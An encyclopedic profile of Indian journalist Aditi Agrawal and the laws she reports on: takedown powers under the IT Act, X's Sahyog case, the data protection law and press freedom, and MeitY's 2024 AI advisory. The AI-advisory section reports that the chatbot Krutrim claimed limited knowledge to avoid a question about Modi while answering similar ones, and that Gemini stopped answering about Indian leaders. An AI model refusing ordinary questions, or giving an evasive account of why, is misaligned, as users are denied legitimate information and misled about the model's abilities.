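# Aditi Agrawal, Indian technology-policy journalist

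## Her career and the laws she reports on

Aditi Agrawal is an Indian journalist who covers technology policy, in particular how the Indian state regulates online speech, personal data and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Her November 2025 profile lists MediaNama, Forbes India, Newslaundry and Hindustan Times as former employers. By June 2025 she was also publishing her own newsletter, *The Tech Trace*. Many of her stories focus on which office sent an order, to which company, under which section of which law, and whether that section allows it.

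### Four newsrooms

MediaNama is a specialist publication on digital policy for people whose work depends on the rules, such as company lawyers, researchers and campaigners. Its founder, Nikhil Pahwa, is a technology journalist and digital rights activist, according to Lawfare's profile of him. In 2026 the site held an afternoon's discussion in New Delhi on a single set of draft amendments, with a reading list, and its invitation used "intermediary liability" and "safe harbour" as terms any guest would know (MediaNama, 2026). A reporter writing for such readers can spend a whole story on one sub-clause. Forbes India, the Indian edition of the American business magazine, has a broader readership of managers and investors, who presumably meet regulation mostly as a cost or a risk to a company. Agrawal worked at both before Newslaundry, but the dates are uncertain.

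Agrawal was at Newslaundry, which describes itself as a reader-supported independent media organisation, from about the autumn of 2022 until at least early 2023, judging by the events she covered. Her bylines there carry no dates. She wrote about the news site The Wire when it suspended its stories on Meta in October 2022 and, with Ashwine Kumar Singh, about the raids in which police seized 18 devices there. She also covered Elon Musk's suspension of journalists from Twitter in December 2022 and draft rules on online gaming, which the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and rights groups, dates to January 2023.

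She wrote four pieces on the gaming rules: an explainer, a news report on the IT ministry taking charge of the industry, and two accounts of the ministry's consultations. She also explained a proposed Telecom Bill and reported on the creation of the Grievance Appellate Committee, a government body that hears users' appeals against platforms' moderation decisions. Another piece was about whether a new data protection bill could force journalists to reveal their sources. Nearly all of this ran as reporting or analysis, though Newslaundry labelled the Musk piece as opinion.

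Hindustan Times is a national English-language daily with a general readership. Her author page there, in a copy from 29 June 2024, lists her beat as technology policy, online free speech, privacy, cybersecurity and surveillance. The thirty stories on the page, dated between 15 May and 26 June 2024, cover a wider range. About half concern the general election, whose results came in on 4 June. Some of these are ordinary political news, such as the Election Commission barring a candidate of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party from campaigning for 24 hours, or Narendra Modi's allies endorsing him as their leader.

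Others are closer to her own subject, data and who gets to see it. In May 2024 the Commission was under pressure to publish the absolute number of votes cast in each phase. Agrawal reported the challenge to its position, in which the senior advocate Kapil Sibal asked how such figures could be secret, and then the Commission's release of the numbers for the first five phases. On 28 May she reported that the figures for the sixth phase had come out within three days of polling, the shortest gap of the season. The same day she wrote about a candidate who, rather than wait for the Commission, had collected Form 17C, the record of votes polled at each booth, from every booth himself. After the count she reported that political advertising had spread to Snap and Spotify, which had about 200 million and 55 million monthly users in India respectively.

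Her telecom stories from these weeks are short and practical, and cover policies that general readers would notice on their phones. She reported that the Department of Telecommunications was going to block 392 handsets linked to 31,740 mobile numbers used in electricity-bill scams. Banks and government bodies would start calling from numbers beginning with 160, because people had learned to ignore the 140 series that telemarketers use. A caller-identification feature was due to be trialled, but many devices might not get it.

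Agrawal also covered a more specialised subject, the draft Digital Competition Bill. The bill would have placed duties on the largest digital companies in advance, whereas ordinary competition law mostly acts after an abuse. The public consultation ran from March 2024 to 15 May. The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), an industry body with more than 550 members, had told the government that it opposed a new law. On 2 June Agrawal reported that four members disagreed and had written to the corporate affairs secretary, urging the ministry to go ahead. Between 19 and 21 June she followed a series of meetings at the IT ministry, where think tanks and then technology industry groups spoke against the bill. The four members' letter shows that the industry was split and that IAMAI's submission did not represent the views of all its members, which readers of the meeting reports alone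 would have missed.

### *The Tech Trace*

It is unclear when Agrawal left Hindustan Times, but her profile listed it as a former employer by November 2025. She publishes a newsletter, *The Tech Trace*, on Substack in numbered editions, most of them about a single development. The first, published on 30 September 2023, was about what governments actually want when they make demands about end-to-end encryption. The second did not appear until 20 April 2025 and described a committee at the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting that gave the government a third way to get online content removed. Ten more editions followed between 10 June and 22 August 2025.

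Several of those ten report on meetings closed to the public, such as a parliamentary committee's session on fake news, which Operation Sindoor (India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025) cut short, and the broadcasting ministry's online meeting with news channels during the same operation. Others follow court cases, including the encrypted email company Proton's challenge to a blocking order and a lawsuit by X (formerly Twitter) contesting the government's takedown system. Edition 9, which has "Corrected" in its title, covers two Reuters accounts that remained blocked on X in India while the IT ministry said it had no requirement to withhold the Reuters handle.

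Agrawal also returned to online gaming, where policy had changed greatly. At Newslaundry she had explained rules under which the industry would operate. Edition 11 of her newsletter, headed "Thoughts", discussed a bill that would in effect ban online money games by making it a crime to offer, promote or finance them. Two days later, edition 12 reported what IT secretary S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, had said about when the law would start, whom it covered and how the government would use its blocking provisions. The two editions are typical of the newsletter, which carries both her own views and plain records of what officials say.

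Other journalists use *The Tech Trace* as a source. The News Minute's *TN, Maharashtra, Bihar and WB police cite contested law to take down tweets* (2025) credited it with two developments in the X case. In an April 2026 discussion published by Frontline (2026), Pahwa attributed a report to "Aditi Agrawal of Tech Trace", so she was still working under that name. The report concerned amendments that the IT ministry issued on 10 February 2026, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026). They took effect on 20 February, as the German broadcaster DW noted, which gave companies ten days. By Pahwa's account, Agrawal reported that Krishnan had told platforms this was enough because they should have started work when the draft came out. Pahwa concluded that the consultation on the draft had been a sham, but he did not attribute that view to Agrawal.

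### The law behind the stories

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is the office that appears most often in her work. It writes the rules under the Information Technology Act, 2000 and India's data protection law, and it runs the procedure for blocking content online. The Home Ministry operates Sahyog, a portal for sending takedown notices to platforms, while the broadcasting ministry oversees news and streaming, and other departments handle telecom and competition policy. One minister has held both the IT and broadcasting portfolios, and Srinivas Kodali, a researcher who took part in the Frontline discussion, argued that this makes it easier for the two ministries to coordinate.

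Most of these rules apply to intermediaries. The IT Act defines an intermediary as any person or entity that receives, stores or transmits electronic records on behalf of others, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026). Telecom companies and social networks both qualify. If a user posts something defamatory, the user is liable, and without special protection the platform might be too. Section 79 of the Act gives intermediaries that protection, known as safe harbour, as long as they do not choose or alter what they carry and they meet the duties of care in the IT Rules of 2021. The government's questions in September 2026 about Meta's status, over advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, were serious for the company because a service that is not an intermediary cannot claim safe harbour.

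Under Section 79(3)(b), a platform also loses safe harbour for a particular piece of content if it receives official notice that the content is unlawful and leaves it up. Someone must still show in court that the platform broke a law. But the platform gains little from defending a stranger's post and may risk a lot, so deleting it is the safer choice. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) explains that the Supreme Court treated Section 79 as an exemption meant to shield platforms in Shreya Singhal v. Union of India, the 2015 judgment on which X later relied.

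Section 69A, by contrast, lets the central government order a platform to block content only on listed grounds, such as national security and public order. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) compares the two sections. The News Minute reports that the blocking procedure has been in force since 2009 and that the Supreme Court upheld it in 2015. The central dispute in X's lawsuit is whether officials may use Section 79(3)(b) to bypass that procedure.

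The legal force of a government document also depends on its type. Parliament passes an Act, and a ministry then writes rules under the powers the Act gives it. A court can strike down a rule that exceeds those powers. The government must lay rules before Parliament, but they can take effect without a vote, so they are much quicker to change than an Act. Pahwa counted seven amendments to the IT Rules between 2021 and April 2026. In an advisory, which ranks below both Acts and rules, a ministry tells companies how it interprets their duties or what it would like them to do. MeitY's March 2024 notice on AI models was an advisory. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) covers a more recent one, which calls on platforms to pass government takedown notices on to affected users but excludes blocking orders under Section 69A.

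For a long time a platform could more or less ignore such a notice. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that no rule had tied MeitY's directions to safe harbour, so companies could contest an advisory or fail to act on it without consequence. Draft amendments of March 2026 would make compliance with the ministry's advisories and guidelines a condition of that protection. The government called the changes clarificatory and procedural. That is hard to accept, because a ministry that can attach legal consequences to its own letters has much less need to write rules. In *Decoding the Amendments to India's IT Rules* (2026), Rudraksh Lakra described the draft as an extension of executive control over speech. Human Rights Watch, in *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026), placed it in a series of amendments that had each given the authorities more control over online content.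 In August an official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might bring the compliance provision into force separately (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026).

An Act may not take effect for some time after Parliament passes it, because the government decides when each section starts. Parliament passed the Telecom Act in December 2023, and Agrawal reported the following June that several of its sections were about to take effect. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act), passed in August 2023, took far longer. In June 2024 she reported IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw's statement that the rules under it would go out for consultation soon. The draft appeared in early 2025 and the final rules that November, about seventeen months after her report. *India's New Data Protection Regime Could Fuel Metadata Surveillance* (Lakra, 2025) describes how the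 Act and rules then come into operation in phases over another 18 months.

The DPDP Act covers digital personal data. An organisation needs a person's consent, or another ground listed in the Act, to handle their data, and people can ask to see, correct or erase what it holds on them. In *India's new data law sparks surveillance fears*, Murali Krishnan (2025) named Amazon, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that must now minimise the personal information they collect. A Data Protection Board deals with breaches.

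Journalists have two complaints about the Act, both set out in SFLC.in's *Implications of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 on Press Freedom and Right to Information*. The Act has no exemption for journalistic work, so a reporter who gathers facts about a named person may be handling personal data like any company. It also amends the Right to Information Act, 2005, which Indians use to obtain government records, making it easier for officials to withhold records containing personal information. Agrawal reported in July 2025 that MeitY had met media bodies to discuss these two points. In November the ministry brought the amendment into force without adding an exemption for the press.

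## Content takedowns and personal data in her reporting

### Two ways to order a takedown

Agrawal has reported on takedowns under Sections 69A and 79(3)(b), which differ in who can issue an order and how much review it gets.

Under Section 69A, another ministry or a state government usually sends MeitY a request, a committee of officials examines it, and the company or the person who posted the content gets a chance to reply. MeitY can then order the content blocked on one of the listed grounds: India's sovereignty and integrity, defence, the security of the state, friendly relations with other countries, public order, or preventing serious crimes connected with any of these. Verfassungsblog (2026), a site on constitutional law, explains that MeitY can block content without prior notice in an emergency. The broadcasting ministry has a similar power under the IT Rules of 2021, though JURIST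 counted seventeen petitions against those rules before the Delhi High Court. If a platform refuses a Section 69A order, its officials face up to seven years in prison and a fine.

The safeguards are weaker in practice than in law. In Newslaundry's *India blocked 55,607 websites in seven years* (2023), Agrawal reported on a study by the Software Freedom Law Centre (SFLC.in), an Indian digital rights group, that counted 55,607 web addresses blocked between January 2015 and September 2022. The government had blocked 26,474 of them under Section 69A, and almost as many were blocked for copyright infringement, mostly on court orders. A confidentiality rule keeps Section 69A orders secret, so people whose posts or sites disappear may never learn why. The committee that reviews the orders consists entirely of government officials. According to a reply to a right-to-information request in August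 2022, it had not unblocked anything since the procedure began in 2009. The Supreme Court upheld Section 69A partly because the government must record its reasons and people can challenge them in court. SFLC.in argued that secrecy defeats that safeguard, and only four such challenges had been filed.

Agrawal also explained why the total of 55,607 was unreliable. MeitY counts a blocked address as one, whether it is a single tweet or all of twitter.com, with its almost 250 million accounts, so the total is a poor measure of how much material Indians cannot reach. The ministry had also given Parliament two different figures for 2017, and on 12 December 2018 it supplied a figure for the year up to 31 December.

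Far more officials can send a notice under Section 79(3)(b). Central ministries, state governments and police forces all send them. They also rely on Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, which requires a platform to remove unlawful content once a court or the government notifies it. The grounds are wider too, because the content need only break some law. No committee has to hear the platform or the user first. In October 2025 MeitY amended the rule so that notices must give reasons and come from senior officers, such as a joint secretary in a ministry or a deputy inspector general of police. A more senior official now reviews the notices every month, but that review, like the one under Section 69A, stays within the executive. A platform that refuses loses safe harbour for the content but does not face the prison term in Section 69A. Since February 2026 platforms have had three hours to act, down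 from 36.

### X's challenge to Sahyog

The Home Ministry launched Sahyog in 2024, after a Delhi High Court order, according to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*. DSK Legal's *Due Diligence over Due Process?* reports that many large platforms told the court they were willing to join, but that X refused.

X went to the Karnataka High Court in March 2025, and Agrawal (2025) summarised its case for the business daily Mint in *X files plea in Karnataka HC challenging Centre's curbs*. X argued, according to the law firm JSA's (2025) summary, that Section 79(3)(b) of the Act sets a condition for safe harbour but, unlike Section 69A, does not give the executive power to issue blocking orders. X concluded that officials were running an illegal parallel system, contrary to the Shreya Singhal judgment.

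That judgment helps X less than the wording of the Act does. The Supreme Court held that a platform must act when it learns of unlawful content from a court order or a government notification, so it evidently expected the government to issue such notifications. X took these to be orders under Section 69A. But Agrawal had treated Section 79 as a separate route in her 2023 article on blocked websites, where she wrote that under Shreya Singhal a platform had to obey a notice from a competent government authority.

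X also filed copies of the notices it had received, which made its complaint much more concrete. The News Minute's *TN, Maharashtra, Bihar and WB police cite contested law* describes them in detail. Agrawal posted the article as her own new story on 30 June 2025, so its credits to *The Tech Trace* refer to her newsletter.

Police in Chennai asked X to remove 18 tweets, including cartoons and posts by opposition parties that criticised or mocked Tamil Nadu's government. In Satara, Maharashtra, police objected to a sixteen-month-old reply that called the state's home minister useless. They named no law that the tweet broke and cited guidelines that the IT Rules had replaced in 2021. West Bengal's cyber police described an edited picture of the chief minister in a spacesuit as a risk to national security. Bihar's police wanted three tweets about a district magistrate removed as defamatory and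 demanded everything the user had ever posted, including deleted material. The railway ministry told X to take down 285 links to videos of casualties from a stampede at New Delhi station in February 2025.

X used these notices to show what officials did with the power, but did not ask the court to cancel any of them. It pointed out that several cited public order or national security, which are grounds for blocking under Section 69A.

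The government told the court that the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), the Home Ministry unit that runs Sahyog, had sent 426 notices covering 110,718 links, accounts and groups in the year to 20 March 2025. About three-quarters of these were WhatsApp accounts and groups, which I4C had targeted mainly for trading scams, impersonating the police and offensive content. X received 66 notices for 802 links by one count, and 68 for 1,083 by another. Thirty-six of X's notices, covering 809 links (possible only under the second count), dated from the 2024 general election, and many targeted opposition accounts' posts about Modi and the home minister, Amit Shah. The government has a good case for a fast channel against fraud, but using it for political posts during an election, with no hearing, is much harder to justify.

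In June 2025 Agrawal reported in her newsletter that X had widened its petition to ask the court to strike down Rule 3(1)(d) as unconstitutional and as going beyond the IT Act. Digipub, an association of digital news publishers, had applied to join the case along with Abhinandan Sekhri, a co-founder of Newslaundry, where Agrawal used to work. On 1 July Agrawal reported that the court had allowed X to challenge the rule. The solicitor general, Tushar Mehta, had not objected to that, but he did object to Digipub and Sekhri joining.

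Their presence could have made a difference because Article 19 of the Constitution guarantees free speech to citizens. X is a foreign company, whereas Sekhri could invoke the right himself. Bar & Bench's *Karnataka High Court reserves judgment in X Corp's challenge to Sahyog portal* reported that Digipub's lawyer addressed the court in the final hearing in July. The judge nevertheless rejected the application to intervene.

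Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed X's petition on 24 September 2025, calling its arguments "devoid of merit" and the portal an "instrument of public good", according to Arvind (2025) in *HC junks X plea against portal*. On the main legal question, he held that Section 79(3)(b) authorises officials to send these notices. He also held that X, as a foreign company, could not claim rights under Article 19. He said social media could not remain in a state of "anarchic freedom", a phrase that Verdictum's *No Social Media Platform Can Treat Indian Marketplace As A Mere Playground* highlighted. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* accused the 351-page judgment of paying "lip service" to the constitutional limits on restricting speech. The point about foreign companies does not settle the whole case, because X had also argued that the rule exceeded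 the Act, and a company can argue that without having a right to free speech.

X appealed on 14 November (Arvind, *X moves HC against Sahyog portal order*, 2025). To show that it generally followed official directions, X said it had complied with 26,641 of the 29,118 government removal requests it received in the first half of 2025, about 91 percent (BOOM, *X Corp Appeals Karnataka HC Again, Cites 91% Compliance Rate*). On 10 March 2026 the High Court asked the government to respond (South First, *Karnataka HC seeks Union government's response on X Corp's petition*, 2026). On 26 March the court listed a separate challenge to the judgment, brought by Digipub and Sekhri, alongside X's appeal (The Quint, *Karnataka High Court declines to issue notice on DIGIPUB plea*).

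The appeal then stalled when the government asked the Supreme Court to take over four cases from the Karnataka and Bombay High Courts and the court stayed them, as Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* reported. The government wants the Supreme Court to rule on whether Section 79(3)(b) is constitutional, according to Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (7 August 2026). On 11 September, the Bombay High Court adjourned two related petitions, one of them by the comedian Kunal Kamra, without setting a new date, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*.

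The stay stopped the lawsuits, but officials kept sending notices. That August, Singh described in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* how officials used Section 79(3)(b), with little transparency, to have posts by journalists, activists and political parties removed. On 14 August, X asked another court, the Gujarat High Court, to modify a direction to join Sahyog, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

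### Fact-checks and suspensions

In January 2023 MeitY proposed requiring platforms and other intermediaries to keep off their services any news that the fact-check unit of the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, had identified as false. Agrawal reported the proposal in Newslaundry's *Content termed ‘fake’ by PIB’s fact check must be taken down* (2023), and pointed out that "intermediary" covers a publisher's telecom provider, cloud host and domain registrar as well as social networks. A finding by the unit could therefore take an article off the internet altogether.

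She also noted that in 2020 the unit had labelled as fake a report that an Uttar Pradesh police task force had told its staff to delete 52 Chinese apps. A senior officer of the task force told Alt News, a fact-checking site, that the instruction was real, and within ten days the central government banned 59 Chinese apps. Pratik Sinha, a co-founder of Alt News, told Agrawal that the government might be best placed to correct some false claims, such as those about its own schemes or recruitment. But he said that the unit gave verdicts without context and mostly picked stories critical of the ruling party.

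MeitY brought in a narrower version on 6 April 2023. According to Amnesty International's *India* (2023), a joint statement with other groups, it covered only content about the central government's business that a government fact-check unit found "fake or false or misleading". Kamra and several press bodies challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court, where two judges disagreed in January 2024. In March the government named the Press Information Bureau's unit as the official fact-checker, and the Supreme Court suspended the appointment a day later. A third High Court judge sided with the challengers in September 2024, and the court struck the rule down.

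Agrawal's most openly opinionated piece on free speech, *Free speech hypocrisy?* (Agrawal, 2022), is about removals by a company owner rather than the government. It covers Elon Musk's suspension of journalists from Twitter in December 2022 and opens with irony: "Elon Musk’s free speech project at Twitter is going well." Most of the rest is reporting, and its criticism is about procedure. Musk had promised in November to leave up an account that tracked his private jet. He then suspended it, along with reporters who covered his company, and accused them of posting his live location. Twitter changed its policy to ban live locations at about the same time, and archived copies from 14 December still showed the old version. The policy required a warning before a permanent suspension, but several of the journalists said they had received none, and Agrawal noted that Drew Harwell of the Washington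 Post had not tweeted anyone's live location. She puts much the same questions to ministries, asking which rule applied, whether it existed at the time, and whether anyone followed the procedure.

### Personal data and the press

Agrawal's reporting on privacy goes back at least to the pandemic. The government launched Aarogya Setu, a contact-tracing app, on 2 April 2020. It made the app mandatory on 1 May and, under heavy public pressure, voluntary again on 17 May, according to MediaNama. That month Agrawal reported for MediaNama on the release of the app's source code, which let outsiders check what the app did on a phone. But the server code was still secret on 1 June, according to FSCI's *Statement on Arogya Setu Source Code Release under Apache License* (2020), so they could not see how the government's servers handled the data the app sent. It was also unclear whether anyone could verify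 that the app in Google's store came from the published code.

Agrawal has also written about end-to-end encryption, which makes messages readable only to the sender and the recipient, in the first edition of her newsletter and in a February 2025 post. In India, the main dispute over encryption is about a clause in the IT Rules that requires large messaging services to identify who first sent a message if a court or the government orders them to. WhatsApp has challenged the clause in court, saying it cannot comply without breaking encryption.

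Journalists' more immediate worry is that the government could use the data protection law to identify their sources. Agrawal (2023) discussed this question in *Could India's new data protection bill force journalists to reveal their sources?*, when the law was still a draft. The site Hindutva Watch republished the article's opening, which covers the first steps of the argument.

The argument starts from the law's definition of a "data fiduciary" as anyone who decides why and how to process personal data. Fiduciaries take on the law's duties, and news publishers were already fiduciaries for their employees' and subscribers' data. Drafts from 2018, 2019 and 2021 exempted journalistic work from some of the duties, but the November 2022 draft dropped the exemption, so the duties extended to news stories as well.

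The subject of a critical story has little reason to consent to the use of their personal data. The expert committee behind the 2018 draft had warned that without an exemption, unfavourable accounts "would simply not get published". The 2022 draft allowed a fiduciary to assume consent where the public interest required it, but its examples, such as debt recovery and fraud prevention, did not include journalism. Reporters might then have to prove to a data protection board that their story served the public. Agrawal gave the example of the Indian Express, which could have had to defend its work on the Panama Papers against complaints from people with accounts in tax havens.

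The bill Parliament passed in August 2023 could expose reporters' sources. Scroll reported that Clause 36 lets the central government demand information from any data fiduciary. If a reporter is a fiduciary, the government could demand notes that identify a source. The Committee to Protect Journalists reported that Indian press groups feared this (CPJ, 2023).

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the last is less certain. The clause covers only information needed "for the purposes of this Act", so its reach depends largely on how broadly officials and courts read those words. The Hindu's *New data law, a barrier to journalistic free speech* was similarly cautious about the risk to confidential sources. Police can already summon documents under criminal procedure law, as the Satara and Bihar forces did when they asked X for users' details. The Act adds another way to reach a reporter's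 sources, one that need not begin with a criminal investigation.

The government has given two quite different replies about the missing exemption for journalists. One came in December 2022, when Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, told Newslaundry that there was "no free pass for anybody". The 2018 committee, however, had proposed exempting only journalists who publicly committed to privacy standards that the regulator considered adequate. Rishab Bailey, a technology lawyer whom Agrawal interviewed, also argued for exempting journalists from some of the obligations, to balance privacy against free expression.

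The second reply came from IT secretary S. Krishnan on 28 July 2025, at the meeting with media bodies that Agrawal covered in her newsletter. The Press Club of India had requested the meeting, and the Indian Women Press Corps, Digipub and the Editors Guild of India also attended, according to The Wire's *PCI and IWPC submit 35 questions to govt*. Krishnan assured them that journalistic work would not fall under the Act, the Guild later recalled in Newslaundry's *Cripple RTI, endanger journalism* (2025). He asked for questions that the ministry could answer in an official FAQ, and the Press Club and the Press Corps sent him 35. But the government refused to amend the Act itself, participants told Down To Earth (*Centre refuses to amend DPDP Act to protect journalists*).

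An FAQ would not bind the Data Protection Board or a court, and an assurance given in a meeting would protect a reporter facing a complaint even less. When the final rules came out that November without mentioning journalism, the Guild asked the ministry to put the exemption in writing, ThePrint reported in *Issue clarification exempting journalistic work from DPDP rules*.

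## How AI governance entered her coverage

Agrawal was covering AI for Hindustan Times months before the government tried to make companies ask permission to release it. In *Centre sets deepfake crackdown in motion* (Agrawal, November 2023), she reported that IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw had promised a regulation on deepfakes, which are images and recordings that AI has made or altered to pass for real. Vaishnaw, who had just met technology companies and academics, said drafting would start that day. The regulation could still be an Act, new rules or an amendment. He promised "extensive public consultation", but Agrawal noted that he had not made clear whether the public would see the draft.

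That regulation was more than two years away, and in the meantime MeitY relied on letters and advisories. An advisory of 26 December 2023 gave companies a week to comply and report back, and it is unclear whether any did. On 14 February 2024 Hindustan Times asked Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, whether the rules on deepfakes would change before that spring's general election. He said no, because he regarded deepfakes as misinformation made with AI, which platforms already had to deal with.

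### The Gemini answer and the demand for permission

Later that month a journalist asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Gemini answered that some experts had described his policies that way. Chandrasekhar wrote on X that the answer broke the IT Rules. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) links the exchange with Gemini to what MeitY did next.

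A week later, on 1 March, MeitY sent platforms the AI advisory. According to Hindustan Times' *Under-testing AI models must get govt permission before deployment*, companies needed the government's "explicit permission" before offering any "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI model to users in India. They also had to warn users that the output might be wrong, possibly through a pop-up asking for consent. Their tools could not allow bias or threaten the electoral process, and synthetic media that could mislead people needed a label or a permanent identifier. The advisory took effect immediately, and MeitY wanted a compliance report within 15 days.

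Lokmat Times reported that Vaishnaw defended the demand by saying companies had released models without thorough testing and apologised afterwards. Chandrasekhar told Hindustan Times that companies could not use the Indian consumer "as a guinea pig". It is reasonable to want companies to test their models before release, but the advisory set no standard for testing and came weeks before an election, after a complaint about one answer on the prime minister.

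The wording alarmed the industry. No company can promise that a language model is always accurate, so "unreliable" could describe every model. The legal site IPRMENTLAW made the same point about the word in the later version. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India". On Monday 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote on X that only large platforms needed permission and that startups did not, according to Asia Financial. The passage on permission contained no such exemption, so startups had to rely on the minister's post. The Economic Times had already reported that the advisory was not legally binding, which seemed inconsistent with its order to comply immediately.

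The advisory was also a sharp change of policy. In April 2023 the government had told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). However, MeitY's plans for a Digital India Act from around the same time mentioned regulating high-risk systems. In *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, Sinha (2024) called the advisory a "rushed foray into AI regulation".

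In a small test, Hindustan Times also put the question about Modi to Krutrim, a model from the Indian company Ola. Krutrim replied that its knowledge of the topic was limited, but it answered similar questions about Xi Jinping and Adolf Hitler in detail. It described Indira Gandhi, the prime minister who suspended civil liberties in the 1970s, as authoritarian but not "a fascist in the traditional sense". By then Gemini was declining to answer questions about either Indian leader and sending users to Google Search.

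A handful of prompts cannot show whether Ola had blocked the subject on purpose, but they suggest that a company is safest if its model does not answer questions about the serving prime minister. The advisory gave companies no reason to avoid such silence.

Hindustan Times also pointed out that the rules list eleven categories of prohibited content and that nobody had explained which one Gemini's answer fell into. MeitY wanted labels on deepfakes but had not defined the word. The labels also had to identify the "first originator", a phrase familiar from the dispute over tracing WhatsApp messages. The newspaper explained that here it meant the source of AI-made content. Such close reading of the text is much like Agrawal's own way of working, but the available copy of the story has no byline, so the credit for the story and for the Krutrim test goes to the newspaper.

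### Rules for hosts, applied to a chatbot

MeitY wrote the IT Rules for intermediaries, and the rule behind the advisory, Rule 3(1)(b), concerns what users post. Facebook stores and displays posts that its users write, whereas a Gemini user only asks a question and Google's model composes the answer.

Google may therefore not be an intermediary for that answer. If it isn't, the rule Chandrasekhar relied on does not apply, but Google also has no safe harbour, and anyone the answer defamed could try to sue it as the publisher. If Google is an intermediary, the rule still concerns unlawful material that users upload or share, and a person who asks whether Modi is a fascist has uploaded only a question. IPRMENTLAW asked whether a user's prompt could itself count as unlawful content and make the company liable for something it cannot fully control.

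The ministry's best reply is probably that a chatbot's answer becomes ordinary user content once someone posts a screenshot of it. That would justify duties on the social network where the screenshot appears, but it is a much weaker argument that Gemini broke the rules by answering one person in private. The ministry also addressed the advisory to "platforms", which neither the Act nor the Rules explicitly define, according to Khaitan & Co's *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India*.

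The demand for permission was even harder to justify. Requiring a service to keep unlawful posts off its platform is very different from requiring it to get software approved before release, and a ministry can create a licensing system only if an Act gives it the power to do so. The Quint's *Is the Govt's AI Advisory an Attempt To Manipulate Information* called the advisory's legality doubtful.

Under the compliance rule MeitY proposed in 2026, a company that ignored a similar advisory would risk legal action, according to Hindustan Times. The company could still argue in court that the ministry had no power to demand permission.

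### The withdrawal

On 15 March 2024, Agrawal reported in Hindustan Times that the IT ministry had removed the requirement for government permission from its AI advisory (*In revised AI advisory, IT ministry removes requirement for govt permission*). *Towards AI sovereignty* (Vipra, 2025), a journal article on Indian AI policy, cites her story for the change. IPRMENTLAW links to the same story as its source for Srinivas's criticism.

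MeitY dropped the permission requirement and kept most of the rest. Companies still had to warn users about unreliable models, through a pop-up or equivalent, and had to prevent bias and protect elections. Synthetic content that could be used as misinformation or a deepfake needed a label or a permanent identifier. If someone altered the content, the identifier had to change to help trace the user or computer responsible.

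IPRMENTLAW found much of this unclear. It asked whether the line under ChatGPT's search bar about possible mistakes would count as equivalent to a pop-up, and whether a fact about a politician could threaten the "integrity of the electoral process". Officials described the new version as guidance but required all intermediaries to follow it, so companies still had little clarity about its legal force.

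IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* welcomed the revision as a balanced approach that had eased fears of over-regulation. In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Nachiappan (2024) saw the quick withdrawal as a sign of agility. Vipra considered the episode typical of policy made in reaction to matters in which the government had a political interest, such as how language models describe certain politicians. Vipra's reading fits the events better because, although the ministry corrected its demand within 15 days, it had made that demand a week after a minister objected to a chatbot's answer.

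### The safety institute

In October 2024 Hindustan Times reported, citing six unnamed people, that the government was planning an AI safety institute. Odisha Bytes' *Indian Govt Mulls Setting Up An Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* summarised the story without naming a reporter, so the credit here also goes to Hindustan Times.

Officials had described the plan at a meeting on 7 October, chaired by Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who ran the IndiaAI Mission. MeitY had sent questions beforehand to companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to industry bodies, engineering institutes and civil society groups. The institute would help set standards and guidelines for AI development but would not act as a regulator. The ministry wanted advice on the institute's structure and partners, and on how it could develop safety tools suited to India's "unique challenges".

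Two other documents support the anonymous account. The Digital Empowerment Foundation, a New Delhi non-profit, sent Singh *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute's Stakeholder Consultation* (2024), a submission dated three days before the meeting. In December 2024 the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that it had held a consultation on the institute's framework, scope and operating model.

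In *India's AI Safety Institute*, Sahiba (2024) expected the institute to become part of the IndiaAI Mission's work on safe and trusted AI. The mission already funded research in this area, and by December 2024 it had selected a first group of projects on subjects such as reducing bias, auditing algorithms and machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model). IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead*, an official article on establishing the institute, describes a second call for proposals, open to Indian universities, research bodies and companies. Its themes were watermarking and labelling, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress-testing tools and deepfake detection. Much of the work therefore consists of grants for tools that other organisations build, and a good deal of it addresses bias and fakes.

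MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), released on 5 November 2025, set out seven principles. *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) described their approach to regulation as light. The guidelines also recommended a governance group, an expert committee and an AI safety institute, according to PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026).

Agrawal has made no known public statement on AI risk as safety researchers usually mean it, such as people losing control of advanced systems, or on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

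### Computing power and Indian models

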